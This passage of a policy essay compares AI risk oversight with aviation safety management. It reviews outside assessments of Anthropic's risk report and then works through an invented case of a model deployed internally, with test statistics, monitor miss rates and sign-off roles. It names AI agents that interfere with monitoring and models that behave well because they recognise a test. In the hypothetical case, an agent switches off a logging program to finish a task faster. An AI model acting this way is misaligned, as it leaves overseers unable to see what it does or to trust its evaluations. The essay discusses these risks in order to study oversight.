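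*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, is the most informative review for the comparison with aviation. It examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. As of July, Anthropic had rated this risk low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

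This is like an airline having no accidents because it seldom flies. The record is good, but it is weak evidence of how well the airline's SMS works, and it will not last if the airline expands. AI developers are like the expanding airline, because their models are becoming more capable every few months.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, that version contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

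METR then got much better access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

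Reading the private version is useful because a public statement can be defensible and still sound firmer than the evidence. For example, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

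The public can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A regulator with a legal duty of confidentiality could read such evidence and act on it, which would be an advantage over publication.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke its access at will. Amodei had compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that METR lacks those supervisors' authority, because a bank can't remove them. But METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning even when the company held a veto. Anthropic also found the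 fourth hacking incident only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside reader improved its search.

These reviews suggest that skilled outsiders can already judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions and whether its public account matches its private one. An aviation regulator makes similar judgments when it assesses an SMS. The reviewers can't yet measure the risk itself, and a government inspector using the same methods would do no better.

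### An invented case: staff get the model first

Companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods before releasing them, if they release them at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers Model 2, an internal system the company had no plans to release, and describes a review process that precedes internal use. A law that applied only at public release would not cover such a model. Calvin complains that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended that framework as necessary for flexibility.

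In a hypothetical case, a law has copied aviation's conditions, and a developer wants its 3,000 employees to use a new model for eight weeks before releasing it to the public. The model's agents could edit the company's code and start small training runs. Employees would run about 50,000 sessions a day.

Giving a more capable model to a new group of users is a significant change, so the head of research has to describe the change and list its hazards. The hazards include agents that interfere with the company's monitoring, agents that reach systems outside the company, and an employee or intruder who steals the model.

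The safety team has run 30,000 realistic test sessions without a serious unsanctioned action. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 5% chance of a clean result like this. Over eight weeks and 2.8 million sessions, that rate would produce about 280 serious unsanctioned actions. The team also tested the automatic monitor by planting 200 forbidden actions in old records. The monitor caught 188 and missed 12, or 6%. If it missed the same share of the 280, about 17 would go undetected.

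The safety manager therefore proposes starting with only 300 employees for two weeks, during which the model's agents could not access the internet or the monitoring code. At the same assumed rate, 70,000 sessions would produce about seven serious actions, and the monitor would probably catch all of them. If it caught none, the plausible upper limit on the rate would fall to about 1 in 32,000, and the company could consider giving the model to everyone.

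The people involved would have different powers:

| Person | What the person signs | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Head of research | The description of the change, and responsibility for running the controls | Can withdraw the request |
| Head of security | A statement that the barriers around the agents work | Can send the request back |
| Safety manager | A statement that the assessment is complete and the evidence accurate | Has no veto, but can take an objection to the accountable executive and the board |
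| Accountable executive | Acceptance of the remaining risk | Can refuse outright |
| Regulator | Nothing | Can stop the plan during a ten-day notice period |

As in aviation, the safety manager has no veto, and the accountable executive also wants the launch. To address this conflict, the law in this case requires any written objection from the safety manager to go straight to the regulator.

The regulator would see the description of the change, the full test results, the monitor's misses and the signatures, with nothing redacted. Its specialists could check the arithmetic and rerun some of the tests, but they could not easily tell whether the model had behaved well only because it recognised a test. Anthropic lists this limitation in its report and acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, the 30,000 clean sessions might be very weak evidence of how the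 model behaves outside tests.

In the second week, the monitor catches an agent switching off a logging program to finish a task faster. The fault lies in the design of the controls, because the agent had permission to change that program and nobody misused the model. The head of research can't widen access as planned. The company has to revisit its hazard analysis and tell the regulator what happened, and the accountable executive has to decide whether 300 people should keep using the model in the meantime.
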